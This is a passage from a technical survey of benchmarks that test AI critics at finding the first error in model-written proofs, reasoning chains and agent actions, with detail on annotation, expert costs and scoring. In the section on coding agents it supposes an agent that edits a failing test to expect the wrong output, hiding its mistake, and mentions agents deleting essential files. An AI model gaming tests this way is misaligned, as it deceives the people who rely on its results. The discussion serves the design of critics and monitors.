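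The average success rate was 23.2% without an editorial and 23.1% with one the model wrote. It rose to 37.7% with the expert editorial, so a better plan would have fixed a good number of the failed attempts. But most attempts still failed, even with a correct algorithm.

An expert also labeled some of the models' editorials, using a rubric with four ways for an algorithm to be incorrect:

- The algorithm is wrong: the main idea cannot solve the whole problem.
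- The algorithm is right but the approach is incorrect, for example a binary search that never converges because of how it updates its midpoint.
- The algorithm gives correct results but is too slow or uses too much memory.
- The algorithm is both inefficient and wrong.

The rubric also has a scale for how much repair an incorrect editorial needs. Its examples of "minor edits" include a missing boundary case and a wrong initialization, which fit the two repairs of the largest-sum function. This scale resembles AdvancedMathBench's distinction between fatal and recoverable errors.

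The expert, an olympiad medallist who did not know which model had written each editorial, labeled 22 editorials by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Fifteen were correct, and 12 of these led to accepted programs. The other seven were incorrect, five because the algorithm was wrong and two because it was too slow, and none led to an accepted program. So in seven of the ten failures, the editorial was already wrong before the model wrote any code.

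One of the five involves a seating puzzle in which students can move only into an adjacent empty seat, so their order never changes. DeepSeek-R1's editorial was based on the assumption that they could move anywhere. A critic that saw only the resulting program might not find a faulty line, because the error is in that assumption about the problem.

The expert never chose the category for a right algorithm with an incorrect approach, though GPT-5's editorial for a problem about paths through a graph came close. The reference solution computes both the longest path ending at each point and the longest path starting from it. GPT-5 used the same general technique but in only one direction, which someone could call the right algorithm with half of it missing. With so few editorials and only one annotator, the category may be empty more because of how this expert applied it than because models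 rarely fail this way.

Some of these distinctions also seem harder to make than others. Hadhoud and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge the editorials using the same rubric. It agreed with the expert in 82% of cases on whether an editorial was correct, but it agreed on how serious the error was for only three of the seven incorrect editorials.

### Errors in the reasoning before the code

The chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it answers is usually much longer and messier than an editorial. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a dataset of human labels for such reasoning. Of its 1,236 items, 373 are programming problems. The reasoning comes from three models, QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

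Because the chains of thought contain many small steps, GPT-4 first grouped the steps into sections, one for each subtask. An item has 16 sections on average. Annotators judged each section separately. If it contained an error, they recorded the number of the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction. They also noted whether the section was useful and whether it introduced a new strategy or reflected on earlier work.

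These labels contain more than a single index. The first wrong step of the first flawed section is the usual first-error label, and the later sections show what else went wrong. The written correction is particularly useful for programs because it shows which repair the annotator intended.

In the programming items, reasoning errors were the most common type (21.5%), followed by formal errors (16.7%), misunderstandings of the problem (12.6%) and programming errors (11.8%). He and colleagues interpret the formal and programming errors as signs of trouble with the details of code. These two types make up less than 30% of the total, so a critic that checked only such details would miss most of the errors in the reasoning.

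However, an error in the reasoning does not always reach the program. A model might decide to start `best` at zero, later try [−3, −1] by hand, notice the problem and add the guard. The first-error label for its reasoning would be the step with the original decision, while the label for its code would be −1, for no error. Both labels would be correct, so a benchmark that used the reasoning label to score critics of the code, or the reverse, would penalise correct answers.

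He et al. asked critics to find all the flawed sections, not just the first. They graded each critic by its F1 score, which combines the share of flawed sections it finds with the share of its objections that are right. On the programming items, GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 43%, and no process reward model exceeded 24%. All these models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current critics.

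It is possible to define a bad decision without asking a person to judge it, by looking at what would have happened if the model had chosen differently. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, give a mathematical version of this idea. Let *x* be the problem together with the reasoning so far, and let *V*(*x*) be the reward the model can expect if it continues as usual. Let *Q*(*x*, *y*) be the expected reward if it takes step *y* next and then continues as usual. The advantage of that step is

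*A*(*x*, *y*) = *Q*(*x*, *y*) − *V*(*x*).

A point in the reasoning is "improvable" if at least one possible next step has an advantage at or above a threshold τ chosen beforehand. If the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, a step's advantage is the change it makes to the probability of success. For example, if a model succeeds 20% of the time from some point but 70% of the time after a better next step, that step has an advantage of 0.5.

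Samanta and colleagues use this idea for training. When a model fails a problem, it identifies its first wrong step, returns to the point just before that step and tries several new continuations. Continuations succeeded nearly twice as often when the reasoning kept from the failed attempt had no errors. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, models learned two to three times faster this way than when they restarted from a random step or always from the beginning.

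This definition does not depend on an annotator's choice of repair, but it does depend on the model. Starting `best` at zero matters a great deal unless the model tests its code and fixes what fails. On a very hard problem, even the starting point can be improvable, before the model has written anything false, because a brilliant first idea would help. The definition is therefore better suited to deciding where a model should try again than to testing critics, since a critic should not have to object to reasoning that contains no mistake.

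### Actions by a coding agent

A coding agent searches through files, runs commands, edits and tests, and many of these actions are neither right nor wrong. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, dealt with this problem when they labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by agents that use tools. Their tasks were not software projects but question answering, web research, function calls and customer service. Still, the labeling rules would suit coding agents fairly well. Each step is one message from the agent, including any tool calls, and gets one of three labels:

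- **+1** if it is correct and clearly advances the task, or if it identifies and corrects an earlier error;
- **0** if it is reasonable but makes little or no difference, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be unavailable;
- **−1** if it is incorrect or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output or repeating a failed action without changing anything important.

The neutral label exists because agents often have to try things to find out how their environment works. A coding agent that opens two irrelevant files before finding the right one has not made a meaningful error. Without a neutral label, annotators would have to mark such steps correct or wrong, and those who chose "wrong" would place the first error much too early.

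Neutral steps were harder for critics to recognise than correct or incorrect ones, and critics often labelled them correct. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for example from whether the agent uses what it found.

They also give −1 to every step that depends on an earlier error, until the agent explicitly corrects the error or moves on to an independent subtask. This rule resembles Hard2Verify's but also specifies when the penalty ends, which is important for agents because they often make a mistake, notice it and recover.

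Suppose two coding agents write the largest-sum function above, run the tests and see it fail on [−3, −1]. One adds the guard, and the other edits the test to expect 0. Under these rules, both agents probably get their first −1 for the incorrect original draft. The first agent then gets +1 for the repair, while the second gets another −1.

A critic that reported only the first error would therefore give the same answer for both agents, although one fixed its mistake and the other hid it. A monitor needs to catch the edited test, so its benchmark should label the first harmful action separately from the first incorrect one. AgentProcessBench uses its −1 label for both. The difference is greatest when an action, such as deleting essential files, cannot be undone. Fan and colleagues use this example to explain why errors by agents can be more serious than errors in mathematics.

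Two annotators labeled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Their rate of agreement on the first error may be different, because once both have marked an error, the rule for dependent steps tends to give them the same labels for a while, even if one of them placed the first error a step earlier. The published figures do not include a separate rate for the first error.

The annotators also saw official solutions and suggested labels from three language models. To check whether the suggestions had influenced the annotators, Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 of the runs without suggestions. This group agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of the steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier and did not introduce a large bias. That may be right, but one would also expect a somewhat lower agreement rate if the suggestions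 had pulled the original annotators towards the same answers.

Finding the first −1 was harder for critics than labeling steps in general. The best of the 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode, labeled 81.6% of the steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of the runs.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the rule for dependent steps helps in practice. They had models label eight attempts at each web research task and used the labels to help choose the best attempt. Without the rule, the share of tasks solved fell from 64.2% to 50.9% when DeepSeek-V3.2 did the labeling in its thinking mode, and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in its ordinary mode, the share rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the rule helps only if the model can reliably tell which later steps depend on an error. The percentages are consistent with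 a set of 53 tasks. If that is the number, DeepSeek solved two more tasks without the rule in ordinary mode and seven fewer in thinking mode.

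## Getting labels from experts and what they cost

Few people can tell where a hard proof goes wrong, and those who can need a long time. Projects that rely on such experts tend to recruit and test them first, then try out the instructions on a few proofs, provide reference solutions, collect labels, and finally either settle disagreements or discard the disputed proofs. Every stage affects the price of the labels, and the last one also affects which errors remain for critics to find.

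### Recruiting and preparing annotators

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues required even their doctoral-level annotators to complete a tutorial and pass a proficiency exam. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues worked with 52 annotators from Turing, a company that produces expert data for AI developers. Thirty-five of the annotators had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field.

Pandit and colleagues began with a pilot. They labeled three solutions themselves, went through samples with the annotators, and revised the instructions in response to comments. They then sent out the remaining solutions in batches and spot-checked them as they came back. A pilot helps even when the annotators are good mathematicians, because some of the rules are conventions that nobody could work out from mathematics alone. For example, a case missing from the main argument should be marked at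 the last step.

For research-level proofs, a doctorate in mathematics may not be enough if it is in the wrong field. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. They asked each problem's authors to suggest referees who knew the area. Finding three referees for each problem, 30 in total, took several rounds of invitations.

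One of the proofs shows why expert review was worth the effort. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had to prove that a certain random process has at most one stable long-run distribution. The model cited a result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only almost everywhere, meaning that there may be a negligible set of exceptions. Handling those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. All three referees recommended rejection, but Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

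### Reference solutions and other aids

The ProcessBench annotators only had to find mistakes in solutions, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, which made them slower and less accurate. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions and answers, but told them to keep checking every step. Pandit and colleagues also provided official solutions, but warned that other approaches might be valid.

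The warning matters more as models improve. A reference solution helps most when the proof takes the same approach, and a reader who relies on it may judge a different approach too harshly. In First Proof, correct solutions to three of the ten problems used different arguments from the human solutions.

Olympiad organizers publish reference solutions, but for research problems someone has to produce the solution first. Two mathematicians estimated that they had spent four to five months of serious effort on one First Proof problem, about lattices. A topology problem took its authors only a few hours. Abouzaid and colleagues also had an expert check each human solution before the test, and the authors revised some as a result. A reference solution can thus take far more work than the labels it supports, although here the authors had done that work for their own papers.

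Annotators often have help from AI models too. Hard2Verify let its annotators use language models, the internet, Python and Mathematica. For AdvancedMathBench, Kong and colleagues showed their experts several model-written assessments of each proof, including guesses at the first wrong step, and told them not to trust these by default. Such help probably saves time, but it lets models influence labels that are later used to test models. This influence appeared modest in AgentProcessBench, but it could be stronger on a hard proof, where annotators have more reason to doubt their own reading.

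### Voting and reviewing

For ProcessBench, three experts labeled each solution independently. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth expert and then a fifth, stopping as soon as three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, they discarded the solution. The table shows how many experts it took to reach agreement on the solutions they kept.

| Test set | Final label | Solutions | First three agreed | Needed a fourth | Needed a fifth |
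|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Flawed | 207 | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| GSM8K | Sound | 193 | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| MATH | Flawed | 594 | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% |
| MATH | Sound | 406 | 91.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | Flawed | 661 | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| OlympiadBench | Sound | 339 | 85.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | Flawed | 759 | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Omni-MATH | Sound | 241 | 80.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |

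The experts agreed less often on harder problems and much less often on flawed solutions. Part of the gap between flawed and sound solutions comes from the task, because there is only one way to label a solution sound, but an expert can place the error in a nine-step solution at any of nine steps. The percentages do not show how often the experts disagreed about whether there was an error at all.

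They also overstate agreement, because they exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions in the finished benchmark, or about 46% of all the solutions they read.

Zheng and colleagues kept 3,400 solutions after discarding 30%, so they started with about 4,860. Each had at least three labels, which makes more than 14,500 in total, but the true number must be higher. According to the table, the solutions they kept needed about 11,900 labels. If each discarded solution had five, those add another 7,300, bringing the total to around 19,000, or 5.6 for every solution in the benchmark. Asking five experts about every solution would have taken about 24,300 labels, so adding experts only when needed saved about a fifth of the labels.

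Pandit and colleagues used review instead of voting. One annotator graded each solution, and three rounds of review followed to resolve disagreements. Kong and colleagues settled doubtful cases by discussion. Both methods can produce a label for a disputed proof that might be discarded under voting. But a reviewer who sees an earlier label may be inclined to accept it, so the final labels are weaker evidence of how often experts would agree on their own.

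### What discarding does to a benchmark

The solutions experts disagree about are often the ones that would test a strong critic hardest. Nearly all experts mark the same step when an error is obvious, but when it is subtle, some miss it and others object to something else. Discarding disputed solutions therefore tends to make a benchmark easier, and the falling agreement on olympiad-level problems suggests this effect is largest on the hardest problems.

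However, the ProcessBench rule keeps some solutions that experts disagree about. If five experts split between two labels, at least three will have chosen the same one, so the solution is kept. A solution can be discarded only if the experts give three or more different labels, for example if two choose step 3, two choose step 5 and one finds no error.

Consider a proof with one subtle error in step 6, where every expert either finds the error or calls the proof sound. This proof always stays in the benchmark, with whichever label has the majority. If the experts work independently, the chance of a correct label depends on how many experts of this kind would find the error:

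| Share of experts who would find the error | Chance of the correct label | Chance of a wrong −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 1% |
| 70% | 84% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% | 84% |

So a proof with an error that most experts overlook will usually be labeled sound in the benchmark, and a critic that finds the error will lose a point. If the experts who overlook it object to various other steps instead, many of the proofs counted as wrongly labeled in the last column will be discarded. In either case, a critic is unlikely to gain a point for finding the error.

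In ProcessBench, about 525 of the 3,400 labels have the support of only three of five experts. These are a good place to start looking for labeling mistakes, particularly the 202 or so labels on flawed solutions from Omni-MATH.

Discarding some solutions is harmless or even helpful. A missing case can defensibly be marked at either of two steps, as in the divisibility proof, and a critic should not lose points for choosing the other one. But a vote of two, two and one looks the same whether the rules were ambiguous or the error was hard to find. Experts have already labeled the discarded solutions, so releasing them with all their labels would let other researchers separate the two kinds.

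Selection before labeling can have a similar effect. To decide which proofs were worth an expert's time, Kong and colleagues had an open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge each proof several times, and measured how much its verdicts varied. If *p* is the share of verdicts that accept the proof, the measure is the entropy

*H* = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

which is highest when the verdicts split evenly and zero when they are unanimous. The team kept the proofs that made the model uncertain and removed those it judged consistently.

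This is a sensible way to avoid paying experts to read easy proofs, but a model can also be consistently wrong. If it misses an error every time, *H* is zero and the proof drops out, just as a correct one would. The same model still accepted 251 flawed proofs in the finished benchmark, which suggests that this happened.

### Refereeing research-level proofs

First Proof used a process closer to journal peer review. The four systems should have produced 40 solutions, but a technical fault left 39. Abouzaid and colleagues replaced the systems' names with random animal names and assigned two or three referees to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June 2026. They could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own judgements. The editors then combined the referees' reports into one verdict for each solution.

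| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or poor citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

Some referees were unsure how to distinguish minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician with the right background fixing the error, and to call it minor if they were confident enough in the result that there would be "no need to review their correction". This resembles the distinction between recoverable and fatal errors in AdvancedMathBench, but it is more precise because it specifies who makes the repair and how sure the referee has to be.

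It did not prevent every disagreement. A proof about matroids, by the academic system ProofCouncil, relied on a claim described as known. Of the two works cited for it, one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They agreed that the gap was serious but debated whether it called for major revisions or rejection, and the editors chose rejection. This disagreement would not affect a first-error label, because it was about the severity of the gap and not its position.

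The referees' main task was to judge the solutions, not to find the first wrong step. Barkallah and colleagues, including Abouzaid, later turned their reports into a benchmark of errors called FirstProofGradingBench. The published verdicts suggest that experts did not disagree about most of the 39 solutions, even though the benchmark contains only 16 of them.

| Stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
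| All refereed solutions | | 39 |
| Remove one system's solutions | 10 | 29 |
| Keep those that all referees rated flawless, or all rated seriously flawed | 13 | 16 |

Barkallah and colleagues removed one system on the advice of the First Proof organizers because its proofs contained many errors each. They do not name the system, but only Momus, from Princeton, fits the counts. Excluding its ten solutions leaves exactly 13 that the editors rejected or sent back for major revisions, which matches the benchmark's 13 flawed proofs. This also implies that the benchmark's "major revisions" group includes rejected proofs, since only three solutions received that verdict.

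Of the other 13 removed solutions, eleven had a verdict of minor revisions. The referees were unanimous on at least six of these, which were removed because the benchmark has no category for that rating. Disagreement can therefore explain at most seven of the 23 removals.

It makes sense to leave out solutions rated "minor revisions" because referees gave that rating both to proofs with small mathematical errors and to correct proofs with missing citations, so it doesn't show whether a proof contains an error. But 17 of the original 39 solutions were at least close to correct, and only three of those remain. The benchmark also can't be used to test whether a critic can distinguish a small error from a serious gap.

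To create the labels, Barkallah and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 each solution with all its referee reports. The model merged duplicate objections and, for each error, quoted the faulty passage and described what was wrong. The team checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the solution. This produced labels for 24 errors in the 13 flawed proofs. The labels give more than a step number because a critic has to identify both where the error is and why it is wrong.

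Barkallah and colleagues treat the list of errors as complete, so they count any other objection by a critic as a false alarm. That seems optimistic, because a referee who has found a gap large enough to invalidate a proof has little reason to list every other mistake in it.

### Hours and prices

The cost of one labeled item in a finished benchmark is

cost = *r* × *t* × *k* ÷ *s*,

where *r* is the hourly rate, *t* is the time per label in hours, *k* is the average number of labels per item, including items discarded later, and *s* is the share of items kept.

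For Hard2Verify, the average solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. At 153 minutes each, the 200 solutions took 510 hours, or about 16 minutes for each of the 1,860 steps. Pandit and colleagues also report a total of "over 500 hours", so the 63 minutes must cover all three rounds of review. They removed unsuitable solutions before the experts saw them, so *s* is 1.

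Pandit and colleagues report the annotators' hours but not their pay. At $100 an hour, a round number used only for illustration, the labels would cost $255 per solution, $27 per step and $51,000 in total. These figures exclude the researchers' own time and any fee to the company that supplied the annotators.

Sound proofs are especially expensive to find. The accuracy figures for Hard2Verify imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were sound, so the experts had to read an average of almost five solutions to find each one. At the same illustrative rate, each sound proof would cost about $1,200.

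In ProcessBench, the number of labels matters more. Each minute per label adds about 320 hours across the 19,000 labels, or $32,000 at $100 an hour. The solutions are shorter and mostly easier than those in Hard2Verify, so a label probably took much less than 90 minutes. But well over a third of the labels were for solutions discarded because of disagreement, which accounts for a large part of the cost.

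Kong and colleagues collected about 2,000 expert annotations to train an automatic verifier, including those for the 888 benchmark proofs. If each annotation took 90 minutes, as a first reading did for Hard2Verify, the work would take 3,000 hours, not counting discussion of doubtful cases. The same work can supply labels for both training and testing, provided that the proofs used to test the verifier stay out of its training data. Kong and colleagues held back 94 proofs for testing.

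Research-level proofs cost even more to check. If all 30 First Proof referees attended both days and worked eight hours a day, they spent 480 hours on 39 solutions. That is about 12 hours per solution, nearly five times as long as for Hard2Verify. At $100 an hour, the refereeing would cost $48,000. Abouzaid and colleagues gave the referees what they call modest research funding, but do not state the amount.

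FirstProofGradingBench reused existing referee reports, so its expert labels took little extra effort. Without those reports, each of its 16 proofs would have required 30 hours of refereeing. Reusing reports is an efficient way to get expert labels, but only where experts have already reviewed the work.

Generating the proofs was much cheaper than checking them. The four systems together cost about $9,100 to run, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote all ten of its solutions for $117. At the illustrative rate, refereeing one of those solutions cost about a hundred times as much as generating it.

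The way models write adds to the referees' work. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the systems tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. One solution included an explanation that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. Several solutions cited papers that do not contain the results attributed to them, so referees had to look up the papers as well as check the arguments. The solutions to the two geometry and topology problems that needed figures had none.

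One way to avoid this cost is to have a model do the checking. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a newer system, Ansatz, passed all ten First Proof problems. A model verifier approved nine of these as full solutions, and the tenth was a partial result. These passes are comparable with the earlier ones only if the verifier is as strict as the referees were.

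Another way to save experts' time is to discourage systems from submitting wrong proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026, an incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank submission or an acknowledged partial result received zero for correctness.

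## Scoring critics against the labels

A critic can disagree with the experts' labels by objecting to sound work or by missing an error, and researchers measure the two separately. In the first-error task:

- accuracy on sound items is the share of solutions labeled −1 for which the critic also answers −1;
- accuracy on flawed items is the share of solutions with a labeled error for which the critic names the same step.

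A critic gets no credit for naming a step close to the labeled one. If the label is 4, a critic that answers 3 scores no better than one that calls the proof sound.

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues combined the two accuracies in a harmonic mean, which Pandit and colleagues call balanced F1. If the accuracies are *a* and *b*, it is

*F* = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues reported that GPT-5 accepted 78.57% of the sound solutions in Hard2Verify (33 of 42) and named the right step in 62.66% of the flawed ones (99 of 158). Its balanced F1 was 2 × 78.57 × 62.66 ÷ (78.57 + 62.66) = 69.72. This measure differs from the F1 score that He and colleagues used for DeltaBench.

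The harmonic mean gives a low score to a critic that accepts everything. In the same tests, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 41 of the 42 sound solutions (97.62%) but located the error in only two of the 158 flawed ones (1.27%). The ordinary average of these accuracies is 49.4, while their harmonic mean, the balanced F1, is 2.50. A harmonic mean is always less than twice the smaller number, so even perfect accuracy on sound solutions could not have raised Llama's score above 2.54.

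Plain accuracy has the opposite weakness on this benchmark. If only the verdict counted, a critic that rejected all 200 solutions would be right 79% of the time.

Balanced F1 gives the few sound solutions as much weight as the many flawed ones, so a single verdict on a sound solution can noticeably change a critic's score. If GPT-5 had accepted one more sound solution, its score would have risen by 0.9 points. Small gaps between critics on Hard2Verify are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

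### From short answers to proofs

Scores on ProcessBench fell as the problems got harder. In results that Zheng and colleagues published in July 2025 for models from 2024, o1-mini scored 93.2 on grade-school problems and 82.4 on Omni-MATH. GPT-4o fell from 79.2 to 53.5, and the process reward model Math-Shepherd fell from 47.9 to 23.8. Averaged over the four test sets, o1-mini scored 87.9, GPT-4o 61.9 and Math-Shepherd 31.5.

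Scores fell much further on proofs. In a comparison Pandit and colleagues published in October 2025, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 58.0 to 2.5.

Hard2Verify differs from ProcessBench in several ways at once. About 78.5% of its items are open-ended, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench. Its solutions come from much stronger models, whose mistakes are likely to be subtler, and its labels follow a stricter standard of justification. Solution length probably explains little, since solutions average about nine steps in both Hard2Verify and the olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench.

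Process reward models may also be at a disadvantage. Pandit and colleagues argue that they measure only whether a step could lead to a right answer, not whether the step is correct.

The 37.3 is also less precise than the critics' scores because it seems to come from only half of the benchmark. This model's percentages are consistent with a set of 100 solutions, 18 sound and 82 flawed.

The reward model did badly, but not worse than chance. Pandit and colleagues describe its score as well below random guessing, but they put random guessing at 50, which is the right baseline for a yes-or-no verdict. A critic looking for the first error has to choose among about nine steps, and one that answered −1 half the time and otherwise picked a step at random would score about 10.

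### Asking for one step or for every step

Researchers can ask a critic for the index of the first error, as Zheng and colleagues did, or ask it to judge every step and treat the first step it rejects as the first error. Pandit and colleagues tried both methods with 23 critics. The table shows six of them, and its every-step accuracies were calculated from the published averages.

| Critic (October 2025) | One index: sound | One index: flawed | Balanced F1 | Every step: sound | Every step: flawed | Balanced F1 |
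|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6 | 62.7 | 69.7 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 75.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.6 | 49.4 | 60.6 | 88.1 | 51.3 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 81.0 | 51.3 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.4 | 39.9 | 45.3 | 90.5 | 42.4 | 57.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88.1 | 30.4 | 45.2 | 97.6 | 20.3 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9 | 12.0 | 21.3 | 97.6 | 6.3 | 11.9 |

Asking critics to judge every step instead of giving one index raised balanced F1 for 12 of them and lowered it for 11. It helped strong critics more reliably, improving six of the seven that had scored highest when giving one index.

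Pandit and colleagues suggest that labeling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely and so find errors better. This fits GPT-5, which located eight more errors, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which located two fewer even though its score rose from 52.46 to 62.78. Gemini's whole gain came from accepting 34 of the 42 sound solutions instead of 22. Weaker critics such as Seed-OSS-36B also became more likely to accept solutions, but they missed more errors as a result.

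A score on the first-error task is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt. Pandit and colleagues recommend trying both prompts on each critic and using the better one.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a critic judging steps in order may miss a wrong step that looks plausible given the earlier ones, and instead name the later step where the contradiction shows up. Their method checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and supports the next. It then tries repairing the suspect steps and uses the results to decide where the error began.

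In results published in September 2026 on the 400 grade-school solutions in ProcessBench, the method raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on flawed solutions from 65.7% to 76.8%, compared with a single reading of the whole solution, but lowered its accuracy on error-free solutions from 93.3% to 90.7%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy on flawed solutions stayed at 80.7%, while accuracy on error-free solutions rose from 79.3% to 95.3%. A simpler method that only looked backwards did almost as well with DeepSeek, locating two fewer of the 207 errors.

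### Newer models on Hard2Verify

Critics can also be scored on each of Hard2Verify's 1,860 steps separately. Scored this way, GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 85.8 in October 2025. Ten months later, in *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the same prompt and got 85.3, essentially the same score.

They then switched to their own prompt, which asks for a list of specific defects and the steps where they occur. The results date from August 2026:

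| Critic | Balanced F1 over all steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 |

The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 with the original prompt, so the new prompt may explain some of the low scores. About 82% of the steps that Opus 4.6 flagged were labeled wrong, but it flagged only 62.5% of the steps with that label. A critic that is told to list defects might reasonably report each mistake once, where it first occurs, and lose marks for the later steps that depend on it, which Hard2Verify also counts as wrong.

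Wang, Singh and colleagues also had three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b list defects independently and then debate them. This group scored 82.3, which was 13 points above the best copy working alone. It cost $12.35 to run on the whole benchmark, compared with $79.13 for one pass by Opus 4.6. Much of the benefit came from pooling the lists. Debate beat a plain union of the models' objections in four of the six groups of models they tried and lost to it in the other two. Majority voting did much worse, because the models rarely flagged exactly the same steps.

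### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Scoring only the verdict can overstate how well a critic locates errors. With the every-step prompt, GPT-5 objected to 148 of the 158 flawed solutions in Hard2Verify but placed the first error correctly in only 107. Its balanced F1 is 89.5 if only the verdict counts and 75.7 if the location counts too. Some of the 41 misplaced errors may be missing cases, which the annotators marked by a convention that the critics weren't given.

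A critic can flag the right step for the wrong reason. Suppose the label for the divisibility proof is 4, for the missing case *n* = 3*k* + 2. A critic might object to step 4 because the proof does not explain why a number divisible by 2 and by 3 must be divisible by 6. That omission is harmless, but the critic would get full credit without noticing the missing case. The scoring in *Reasoning Jury* also has this limitation, as Wang, Singh and colleagues acknowledge, because it ignores the explanations given for the flagged steps.

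VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests critics, takes the reason into account. Kong and colleagues compare each critique of a flawed proof with the expert's comments and give it one of four scores:

- 1 if it finds the first fatal error and every recoverable error before it, with no significant false objections;
- 0.75 if it finds the first fatal error but misses a recoverable one or adds a few minor false objections;
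- 0.5 if it rejects the proof but misses the first fatal error or mostly objects to the wrong things;
- 0 if it accepts the proof.

If a proof has only recoverable errors, the score depends on how many of them the critic finds. If the proof is sound, the critic scores 1 for accepting it and 0 for rejecting it.

In the proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter, step 5 has a sign slip and step 9 has a fatal gap. A critic that reports both errors scores 1, one that reports only the gap scores 0.75, and one that reports only the slip scores 0.5. Scoring against a first-error label would reverse the order of the last two.

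The table compares the two scoring methods for six of the eleven models that Kong and colleagues tested in July 2026. The accuracy on sound proofs comes from the verdict-only scoring.

| Critic | Sound | Flawed, verdict only | Balanced F1 | Flawed, with reasons | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
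| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 32.0 | 47.9 |

Taking reasons into account lowered balanced F1 by an average of 9.0 points, and the best score was 65.1. The models tested all date from July 2026 or earlier, so the results do not cover newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5.

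The 9-point drop understates the problem, because a critic that rejects a flawed proof for entirely the wrong reason still gets half a point. Correct rejections averaged about 0.79 points across the eleven models. An imperfect critique loses either a quarter or half a point, so roughly 43% to 86% of the correct rejections must have come with a critique that missed something or added something false.

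### Using a model to grade the critiques

Kong and colleagues use gpt-oss-120b to decide whether a critique matches the expert's annotations. They give the model the proof, the critique and the annotations, and tell it to treat the annotations as the truth and not to grade the proof again. An objection counts as a match only if it names the same step, gives essentially the same reason and has support in the text of the proof. Human assessors agreed with the model's grades 96.7% of the time.

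Barkallah and colleagues use GPT-5.5 in a similar way for FirstProofGradingBench. The model first identifies the core of each known error, such as the exact false statement or the missing condition, and then checks whether the critic found the same defect. In the divisibility proof, "nothing covers *n* = 3*k* + 2" would pass, but "step 4 needs more justification" would fail because it only points to the right region.

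Letting a model judge other models is less circular than it may seem, because the grader only has to recognise whether two passages describe the same error. This takes far less mathematics than finding the error, so gpt-oss-120b can be used as a grader even though it does badly as a critic, having accepted more than 60% of the flawed proofs on VerifierBench.

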